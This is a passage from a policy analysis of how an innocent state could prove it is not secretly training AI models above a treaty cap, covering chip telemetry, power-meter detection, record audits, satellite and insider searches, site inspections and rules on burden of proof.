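Cankaya's fallback is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the state prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It would replace the isolated computers. In one published test, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) took 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. But these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

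### Readings from the chips

Random checks can test only work that left a record. If a state found a way to run a model without its traffic crossing the taps, no number of checks would reveal it. As with programs that no search would find, the remedy is to use another method that fails for different reasons.

One possible record is telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, such as its temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and other jobs, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A program that learned from these runs distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and mistook 3.06% of the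 other work for training.

Training is recognisable partly because it uses about three times as much energy as only processing the same text. This is because, after a model processes the text, working out how to adjust its parameters takes about twice as much computation as the processing did.

Over five rounds, the researchers then disguised training as other work and retrained the program on the disguises. Each time, they tested it on kinds of disguise it had not seen. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, but only 43–87% of the hardest cases, whose designers had studied how the previous version worked.

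Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is guilty, and the readings show no training. If a guilty state would not have disguised its work, that estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If a guilty state would have used the best disguise in the study, the estimate should fall only to about 20%. At a false alarm rate of 3%, a data centre with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 3,000 of them flagged at any moment.

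The largest test used eight chips, and the result holds only if the readings are genuine. The state controls the chips and their software, so it could send false readings unless the hardware prevented it. Rahman and Tajdari list what preventing this would require, including a tamper-resistant way to read the chip and a signed channel to the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the security features of existing chips have a mixed record, and Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states would both trust.

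### A power meter on the building

A verifier could put its own meter on the power supply instead of trusting the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in October with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train one model together, they compute, pause to exchange results and compute again, about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm, while ordinary inference traffic is irregular.

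The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers followed it with a tracking method used in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves. In five-minute windows, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only about two readings a second.

They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, in 46 settings altogether. The tracker still detected at least 95% of the training in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

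A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, and a day contains 288 such windows, but they are not independent chances to detect it. A run whose rhythm is hard to see in the morning is usually still hard to see in the afternoon. The chance of missing a run all day is therefore higher than 0.73^288, the near-zero figure that would follow if each window gave a separate 27% chance of detection. A single alarm is also inconclusive, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an innocent building would set off about three alarms a day.

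Kimpson and colleagues therefore keep a running score, which starts at 1. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows from an innocent building and find the share p that look at least as much like training. They then multiply the score by:

1 / (2√p)

A window more suspicious than 99% of innocent ones (p = 1%) multiplies the score by 5, and a middling one (p = 50%) multiplies it by about 0.7. These factors average 1 for an innocent building, so however long the verifier watches, the score has less than a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, the level that sets off the alarm. The alarm sounded three times in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

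Against the most effective disguise, the method caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the score did not tend to grow, so watching for longer would not have helped. An accuser who initially thought guilt 30% likely, and assumed that a guilty state would use this disguise, would still think it about 5% likely after a day without a detection, and only slightly less likely after a year without one.

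In a trial with a model of only 30 million parameters, disguised training also needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. At that rate, a hidden run would occupy nearly twice as many chips or take nearly twice as long. It would fill nearly twice the share of the records, making it easier for random checks to find. The increase may be different for a large model.

No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre with many chips. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power data. An alarm shows only that the power load has a regular rhythm, which large batches of routine inference and permitted small-scale training can also produce. The meter can't reliably measure how large a run is.

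An alarm is therefore more useful for choosing which records to open than as evidence of guilt. If the meter records a suspicious rhythm between two and five one morning, the verifier can challenge the hashes from those three hours, and an innocent state can show that the building was running routine tests.

### What nobody has built

Companies already sell network taps, and the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But nobody has built the complete system Cankaya describes, and Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the draft. Cankaya has not settled how to install the taps securely, power them, or raise an alarm that neither side could suppress. The taps also work only if nothing can leave the servers by another route, and researchers have yet to show that they can block those routes cheaply in a large data centre.

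The design is least developed for training, which is what the accusation is about. For inference, the taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips, and the traffic between groups is modest. For training, they would have to surround the whole cluster or copy the much faster traffic between its chips, and engineers are still testing whether copying that traffic is practical. Exact re-running is also at an early stage. Cankaya has demonstrated it for a four-billion-parameter model, using software not yet built for speed.

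The verifier also needs to tell a genuine training record from an invented one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several tests, such as requiring the state to use the training data in a random order that it could not have chosen, but researchers have done only limited experiments on them. According to the paper, states could probably get around most of the technical methods until there is much more research. An accuser would therefore have good reason to discount the evidence from an innocent state that adopted this system today.

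### When an honest state loses its records

In Cankaya's scheme, a state that can't produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, fails the challenge outright. The rule is strict because a guilty state could otherwise blame a broken disk whenever the verifier chose a record that would expose it.

Honest states lose records too, because disks break and companies delete files or go bankrupt. If an honest state has lost 0.1% of its records, the chance that 300 random checks will hit at least one missing record is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. With the 3,800 checks needed to find a run of 10^24 FLOP, it is 98%. To keep the risk of failing 300 checks below 1%, the state could lose no more than about one record in 30,000. A lower cap requires more checks, so more honest states with missing records would fail.

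Keeping two copies in different places would solve most of this. If each copy independently loses 0.1% of its records, only about one record in a million disappears from both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data from inference for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. At the same prices, storing both copies for nine years would cost about 2% as much as the processing.

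The hashes are still useful if records are lost. A customer may have kept a copy of a lost conversation, or the state may be able to regenerate it from the inputs, and the hash will confirm that the recovered version is genuine. The hashes also show how much is missing, whereas Iraq's inspectors could only estimate how much anthrax was unaccounted for. In the example above, 0.1% of the year's records cover about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Losing them could conceal a run of 10^24 FLOP but not one of 10^25. An honest state can also report a loss as soon as it happens, before it knows which records the verifier will pick. This makes the loss less suspicious, although a guilty state could report one early too.

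A surviving record can also produce the wrong answer when the verifier re-runs it. Chip memory suffers at most about 30 random errors per billion hours of use, or up to 26 a year across 100,000 chips, so these errors should hardly ever affect the few hundred records the verifier opens. Software errors and incomplete logs are more likely causes. Cankaya treats these mismatches as grounds for investigation rather than proof of cheating, and cites the overconfident judgments about Iraq's weapons as a warning. But if the parties get used to dismissing mismatches as glitches, cheating can go undetected. Running the system on ordinary work beforehand would show how often honest mismatches occur.

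Privacy creates a harder conflict. The records would include what people typed to AI models, which could contain medical details or state secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies might keep such data for only a few days, but an accusation may come years later. The verifier could choose its sample as soon as the hashes arrive and let the state delete the other records. An accuser who later became suspicious of a particular week would then have only the verdicts from that week's sample. Deleting only conversations and keeping every training record would not help, because a guilty state would have labelled its training as conversations.

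## Can searches and site visits rule out a hidden training cluster?

Counting chips and checking records covers only the data centres a state has declared, and the state might have unlisted chips in another building. An accuser can search for such a site with satellites and electricity data, question suppliers and insiders, or send inspectors inside. Most of these methods miss sites below a certain size, and several work only if the accused state agrees.

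### Finding a data centre from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock and uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

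| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Most it could train in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
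| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units, as on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last column assumes the same chip speed and 40% utilisation as the earlier calculations. The data centre counts date from 2023 and are probably too low.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested this kind of search by writing a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that it found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four misses don't prove that the program can never find small sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. A rough rule for small samples is to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which puts the chance of finding a small site at 1 in 6, or 17%. The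 paper doesn't give the number of large sites, but if there were 18, the same rule would put the chance of finding one at 19 in 20, or 95%, rather than 100%.

Satellites can photograph an accused state without its consent, and private researchers already use such images. In late November 2026 Epoch AI's map of AI data centres listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates that the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. *How to Catch a GPU* put the share at 15% of chips in July, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, so the map may have grown less than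 they suggest.

Most of the missing half is probably not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also says that many sites under 100 MW are obscure enough for it to miss. It finds sites through sources such as company announcements, news stories, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier work. A state with a secret site would try to keep it out of all of these, so the 46% can't be used as the chance of finding one.

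The map also gives a reason to doubt a perfect score above 10 MW. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though nobody disguised it, and according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Satellite images can also test whether a declared site is as big as the state says. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates the power of the computers inside, usually to within a factor of 1.4. If a state declared 20,000 chips at a site with enough cooling for 100 MW, an accuser could ask what the extra cooling was for. But the method can go badly wrong, as when Epoch AI calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

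Thermal images help show whether the equipment is running. Epoch AI uses drone footage for this, but a drone needs permission to fly over the site, and a government with something to hide can refuse. Satellites don't need permission, and at least one commercial thermal satellite now takes images at 3.5-metre resolution, day and night.

### Electricity, suppliers and insiders

Utility records show which customers use a lot of power day and night. A 10 MW load is easy to see in them, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. In the same records, a 1 MW data centre looks like a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100 kW one looks like any of millions of American businesses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International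 Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government could probably hide a site of that size.

An accuser needs the utility's cooperation to get electricity records, and in practice that usually requires the accused state's consent. The records also won't cover a site that generates its own power. They are still useful, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use far more electricity than such buildings normally do.

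A cluster of a given computing power will also become harder to detect from images and electricity data each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that work per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would run about 41,000 H100-equivalents, and a site with 10,000 would need only 2.4 MW, less power than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

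Chip suppliers' records don't have this problem, because they list chips wherever the chips end up. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend concentrating on the chips, which fewer than 20 factories make. A search for data centres would mostly find irrelevant buildings, because more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI when the two were writing. The accused state can't withhold a foreign supplier's records, though it controls those of its own chip factories. The records show who bought a chip but often not where it is now. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips will remain untraced, and uses that number as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

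Insiders can reveal a site of any size, because somebody has to build, wire and repair it. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If 100 people know, it is about 10%. The one in a thousand figure is only an illustration, and a state could lower the real chance a good deal by vetting its staff and having them watch one another.

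Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, and note that both have strong precedents. Hussein Kamal's defection from Iraq showed how much one senior insider can disclose without permission. Private interviews, however, need the state's agreement, and the state may have coached the people it sends.

### Sites that a state tries to hide

Clymer's results and Epoch AI's map come from sites that nobody was hiding. A state that had broken an agreement would presumably try harder to hide its sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searchers could find most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000. It considers a site with 100,000 difficult to conceal.

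These limits are rough. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that the effect of concealment is very uncertain. It also considers only technical feasibility, and a government's legal objections could stop a search well before technical limits did. For a compute cap of 10^27 FLOP, the uncertain range is very wide, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the cap in under ten months, but one with 10,000 would need about eight years.

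A data center on the seabed would have no visible building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a large model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, at 150 to 200 MW, but repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and some of the most common repairs involve unplugging a part by hand.

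An underwater cluster would be hard to spot once it was running. Satellites couldn't see it through the water, and in most coastal waters its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. That would usually put the device inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast, so it would have to be placed with the state's consent or in secret. The cluster's hum could also be confused with that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which has the same mains frequency.

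An underwater site is easiest to detect while the state is building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Observers can track these ships, but tracking them would not help if the state had laid the cable before anyone was watching. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but much less likely than one underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

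All of this evidence is weaker if training is spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes several countermeasures. The 16-chip rule in MIRI's draft treaty now also covers any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of attached fast memory, the total for 16 H100 chips. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of evading the treaty and forces evaders to use five times as many sites.

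The treaty would also have states locate and track most existing chips from the first day, protect and reward whistleblowers, and allow the United States and China to inspect sites at random or on suspicion. MIRI argues that such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would reveal it, so it considers success highly unlikely. The argument about technicians is good, but the cost figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to a scale nobody has tried, and MIRI released them before the full study.

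### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Inspectors can establish what is in a building of any size if they know which building to visit and can get in. In 1998 American officials thought they knew where to look in North Korea, which was digging a huge complex inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from its nuclear centre at Yongbyon. North Korea had promised in a 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, to freeze its nuclear weapons program, and the Americans feared that it had moved the work to the new site.

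NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which spells the name differently, says North Korea at first claimed to store food there and asked for $300 million to let anyone in. It dropped the demand after months of talks. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States agreed to a pilot potato-growing program and kept sending food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI says North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million.

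Fourteen Americans arrived at a North Korean tunnel complex on 18 May 1999. According to the State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they spent two days walking back and forth through the tunnels on a route they planned themselves, measuring and filming every underground area. They saw no sign that North Korea was hiding any part of the complex. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that the State Department concluded on 28 May that the complex was empty and that North Korea was not using it to break the 1994 deal.

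The bare rock was better evidence than an empty room would have been, because North Korea could have trucked equipment away in the five months between the first talks and the visit, but it could hardly have turned a finished plant back into unfinished tunnels. Reporters asked the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, how he knew North Korea had not fooled the team. He replied that there had been no deception, the Acronym Institute reported.

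The visit couldn't show why North Korea had dug the tunnels. Rubin said the United States had secured the right to return so that it could "fully remove our suspicions about the intended use of the site". A second team went in May 2000 and found conditions unchanged, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). According to NTI, critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert the site later. The visits also provided no information about the rest of the country, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

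The same limit applies to a visit to a suspected data centre. Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a hidden cluster, and a 60% chance that such a cluster would be in a particular building. Of 100 such states, 18 have a cluster in that building, 12 have one elsewhere and 70 have none. If inspectors would recognise a cluster 95% of the time, a clean visit lowers the probability of a cluster in that building from 18% to 1.1%. The probability that the state has a cluster anywhere falls only from 30% to 15.6%, because the 12 states with a cluster elsewhere also pass the inspection.

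### Access agreed before the accusation

Chips are easier to remove than rock, so if the two governments bargained for five months over a suspected data centre, a guilty state could sell or move the chips and fill the hall with ordinary servers. If it had a 70% chance of doing this without leaving a trace, the clean visit in the example would lower suspicion about the whole state only to 26%, compared with 15.6% for a visit without delay. An innocent state that bargained just as long would therefore lose most of the reduction in suspicion that a prompt visit would have given it.

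Standing access, agreed before any accusation, removes the delay and makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt. In 1999, a refusal by North Korea could have meant that it was hiding something, wanted more food, or disliked having Americans walk around a security site. A state that has already agreed to what inspectors may see and how soon has fewer innocent reasons to turn them away. Suppose that under such an agreement a guilty state would refuse half the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. A refusal would then raise a 30% probability of guilt to 81%. In the earlier example of Iran, where even an innocent government had good reason to refuse, it rose only to 34%.

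Repeated visits also let inspectors check for changes. The American team that returned to Kumchang-ri could say that nothing had changed because an earlier team had measured and filmed the tunnels. At a data centre, inspectors with photographs of the power supply and rows of racks from a year earlier would notice a new transformer or wall.

Inspectors could regularly visit every large data centre. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That number of facilities is close to the highest estimate of how many data centres exceed 10 MW, although there are surely more now. Inspectors could not visit every site above 0.1 MW, because there are at least 10,000 known data centres of that size and millions of other buildings with similar power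 use.

### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site in that member's territory. None has done so, although several have accused others of breaking the treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't invoke such inspections when the violator's patron is a great power. They don't give an example, but a small country that accused a large country's ally would risk its trade or its security, and its neighbours would share most of the benefit.

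An accuser also has good reason not to request an inspection. In the example above, an accuser with a 30% suspicion of the state and an 18% suspicion of the building has only a 17% chance of finding anything. If it finds nothing, it will have offended the other government and perhaps revealed where its information came from. The accused state would get some credit for a clean result, but it can't count on anyone to request the inspection.

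For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring equipment detects something unusual, so that no government has to make an accusation. False alarms would make this difficult. In simulation, the power-meter alarm designed by Kimpson and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a day of observation. If monitors watched 1,325 buildings and began a new test each day, they would get one or two false alarms a day, or nearly 500 a year, about a sixth of the IAEA's annual number of verification activities. Permitted small-scale training could set off more alarms. Automatic inspections would also cover only buildings that already have a meter, so someone would still have to make an accusation about an undeclared building.

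### Visiting a military data centre

An accused state may have a legitimate reason to keep foreigners out. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centres run governments' classified networks, which makes physical inspection politically difficult. But a state that wanted to hide a cluster might put it on a military base to keep inspectors out, so an accuser would pay particular attention to a building that inspectors can never enter.

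*Managed access* means arranging a visit so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. For example, under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a banned missile (Andersson Sundén et al.). They could do this without studying how the factory made its missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

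Inspectors of a data centre might need to find out whether it holds more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and, if it does, whether they are training a model. They could begin outside with the power supply. If they have checked every cable and generator and the building can draw only 2 MW, it can't run more than about 2,000 H100-equivalents at a time, whatever is inside.

Inspectors could then go in under escort, after the staff had switched off the screens and covered the equipment labels. Suppose the hall has 500 racks and each holds at most 32 AI chips, so 1,000 chips would fill at least 32 racks. If they chose 50 racks at random and checked only the type of chip in each, they would have less than a 4% chance of missing all 32, and they wouldn't need to know what any of the computers was doing. This works only if the state doesn't know in advance which racks they will choose and nobody moves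 equipment during the visit.

If the building holds AI chips for permitted military work, inspectors still have to learn whether those chips are training a forbidden model. Inspectors could use the power meter from Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, clamped onto an input cable and secured against tampering by the operator. A record of the building's power use might reveal when the military was busy, so the two sides would probably want a sealed device that released only the result.

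Managed access can't do much if the state closes part of the building altogether. The power supply still limits what that part could hold, but a 100 MW limit is too high to reassure anyone.

### What a year of finding nothing is worth

On the assumption about Clymer's sample, satellite images alone would have a 95% chance of finding an unconcealed cluster above 10 MW. By the same calculation as before, a search that found nothing would then lower a 30% suspicion of such a cluster to 2.1%. For an unconcealed site below 10 MW, the chance of detection is 17%, and suspicion would fall only to 26%.

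A guilty state would probably conceal its cluster, and no published test has measured how well any method finds concealed clusters. The detection rates in the next table are therefore guesses. Each rate is the chance that a method would find the site within a year, and the rates follow the order of difficulty in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Concealed site (H100-equivalents) | Images and power data | Supplier records | Insiders | Any of the three | Suspicion after a clean year |
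|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 94% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 75% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 2% | 12% | 27% |

For a site of 10,000, the chance that all three methods miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 25%. This assumes the methods fail independently, which is generous to the searchers, because a state that is good at fooling one may be good at fooling the others. If one guilty state in five could defeat all three, suspicion after a clean year would be 9.6% even for a site of 100,000. In that case, for the reason given earlier, it could never fall below 7.9%.

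The compute cap determines which row of the table matters. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a state that wanted to finish a forbidden run within a year would need about 79,000 chips, which is close to the top row, where an accuser that acts only above 4.8% would be satisfied. The state could use 10,000 chips instead, but the run would take about eight years. Well before it finished, two yearly searches that found nothing would lower suspicion to 2.6%, provided that the second search wouldn't miss the cluster for the same reason as the first.

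79 chips could break a cap of 10^24 within a year, and a search that found nothing would barely change the accuser's mind. Even after ten years of finding nothing, the accuser's suspicion would still be 11%, again assuming that each year's results are independent.

Standing access would help most with sites of around 10,000 chips, where images and power data turn up suspicious buildings that might be innocent. If the right to visit those buildings raised the detection rate for images and power data from 40% to 70%, suspicion after one clean year would be 5.1% instead of 9.7%. Access would do little to expose a site of 100 chips, because nothing about the building would prompt inspectors to request a visit.

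## What rules would let an innocent state clear itself?

By the last section's rough figures, a year of searching that finds nothing would lower an accuser's suspicion of a hidden 10,000-chip cluster from 30% to about 10%. Unless the two sides have already agreed whether 10% is low enough, the accuser can decide after seeing the result. A treaty could settle this in advance, along with who has to produce evidence, what an accuser must reveal, what happens to a state that corrects its declaration, and who can declare a question closed. Governments have argued over most of these points before.

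### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year and that Washington was asking for seven. Earthquake detectors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet officials feared the inspectors would spy. Khrushchev also believed that American negotiators had hinted they would settle for about three and then backed out.

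The two sides also disagreed on inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. An example shows what that judgment depended on. Suppose 20 tremors a year look suspicious, inspectors choose at random which ones to investigate, and a visit to the site of a real test always exposes it. Suppose also that the accuser initially sees a 30% chance that the other side is testing.

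| Secret tests in the year | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Suspicion after 3 clean inspections | Chance that 7 inspections find one | Suspicion after 7 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 27% | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 15% | 92% | 3.4% |

If a single secret test would do serious harm, neither quota offers much reassurance. If a cheat would need five tests, seven inspections would satisfy an accuser that acts only above 4.8%, but three would not. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious tremors first, so both quotas would do better than the table shows. The two governments argued about the number of inspections, but they first needed to agree on how much cheating would matter. For AI, governments would need to agree on how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find.

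### Saying in advance what is enough

A treaty can specify how good the search must be, but it can't sensibly promise that suspicion will fall to an agreed figure, because it can't control how suspicious each government is at the start. Suppose the parties agree that a question closes once inspectors have made checks with a 90% chance of finding a run above the cap. If the checks find nothing, an accuser that started at 10% suspicion would end at 1.1%, one that started at 30% would end at 4.1%, and one that started at 50% would end at 9.1%. If all three act when suspicion is above 4.8%, the third can see before signing that a 90% standard won't satisfy it, and can ask for 95%, which would bring its suspicion just below that threshold.

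The parties would still have to agree on how to estimate the chance of detection, and opponents of a treaty can exploit that. In the test-ban debate, the two sides argued over cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. According to Daley, opponents of the ban stressed the assumptions that most favoured a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what a state would suffer if caught. He expects the same dispute over AI, with some demands that look like engineering requirements but are meant to prevent an agreement.

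He proposes testing evasion methods before anyone makes an accusation, using scenarios both sides have agreed on, and having independent teams repeat the results. For sensitive methods, a panel that both sides trust would keep the details secret and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. This would help an innocent state a good deal, because an accuser that thought of a new hiding method after a clean search would have to persuade the panel that it could work, instead of just mentioning it.

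A cheating state can also learn from a published standard exactly what it has to get around. The standard will go out of date as algorithms improve, and because developers can now improve some models without a new training run, by giving them more computation when they answer questions. The parties could revise it every year or two, provided that each revision applied only to later cases, so that the standard would not change for a state already under review.

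### What the accuser owes

An AI treaty could divide the burden of proof according to who is likely to have the evidence. The state would have to account for every chip listed in a manufacturer's or importer's ledger. Once it had filed its declaration and passed the agreed checks, the burden would shift to anyone alleging further chips, who would have to name a building, a shipment or a period and give some reason for the allegation. The state would then have a fixed number of days to respond with documents or access, and if it didn't, the burden would return to it.

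Intelligence agencies will object that naming a building warns a guilty state and may expose a source. A partial answer is to let the accuser give its grounds to the inspectorate in confidence, and the inspectorate would tell the accused only where inspectors want to go. The accused would then have to trust the inspectorate to reject bad tips, even though inspectors in Iraq worked closely with foreign intelligence services.

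Without such a duty, or anyone to check the grounds, an accusation can stay open indefinitely. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that received American money, and produced documents that it said came from the program. The two countries replied that the laboratories did public-health work, and that the American program had begun after the Soviet collapse to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks.

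The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. Daley writes that talks on creating one failed amid disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Agreement was also harder because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can call a meeting of the other members, or complain to the UN Security Council and supply its evidence.

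Russia did both. The members met in Geneva that September and could not reach a consensus. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigative commission of its fifteen members, which would have included the accuser and one of the accused. On 2 November China voted with Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, and that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

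Russia could therefore go on saying that nobody had answered its questions, and Ukraine had no finding in its favour to cite. Russia had a fair point that nobody was equipped to test its evidence. But if a treaty had required an accuser to satisfy a technical body before its complaint could proceed, that body would have tested Russia's documents as well as the laboratories.

### Inviting the inspectors in

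That same autumn, Ukraine had a much better way to answer a different accusation. In late October, Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, and named two institutions. Ukraine invited the IAEA, which already had the right to inspect nuclear material in the country. Inspectors visited both institutions and a third site, and on 3 November, one day after the vote on the laboratories, the agency reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials at any of them.

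A state with a right to request inspection of itself doesn't have to wait for a rival's challenge, which may never come.

An invitation to inspectors is little evidence of innocence if the accused state chooses the site. A guilty state would show them a building it knew to be clean and pass as reliably as an innocent one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Ukraine's invitation was stronger evidence because Russia had chosen two of the three sites. An AI treaty could give the accused state the right to call in inspectors and give the inspectors the right to choose the sites, starting with any the accuser has named. The inspectors would also have to arrive within a day or two, since chips are easy to move.

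A good inspection may not convince the accuser. President Vladimir Putin welcomed the idea of an IAEA visit but said that Ukraine was already covering its tracks, which gave him a reason to dismiss a clean result in advance. A state accused of having a covert AI program has nobody to invite, because no international body has inspectors trained to examine a data centre.

### Late corrections and small gaps

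Suppose an honest government finds 3,000 chips that it left out of its opening declaration. Reporting them proves that the declaration was wrong, as Iraq's admissions did without bringing any relief from sanctions. If it keeps quiet, somebody may find them. Let R be the penalty for reporting, H the penalty for being caught, and d the chance of being caught. On self-interest alone, the government reports when:

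R < d × H

If a state with a covert program thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is less than a tenth of the penalty for hiding the program. An amnesty reduces the penalty for confessing to close to zero.

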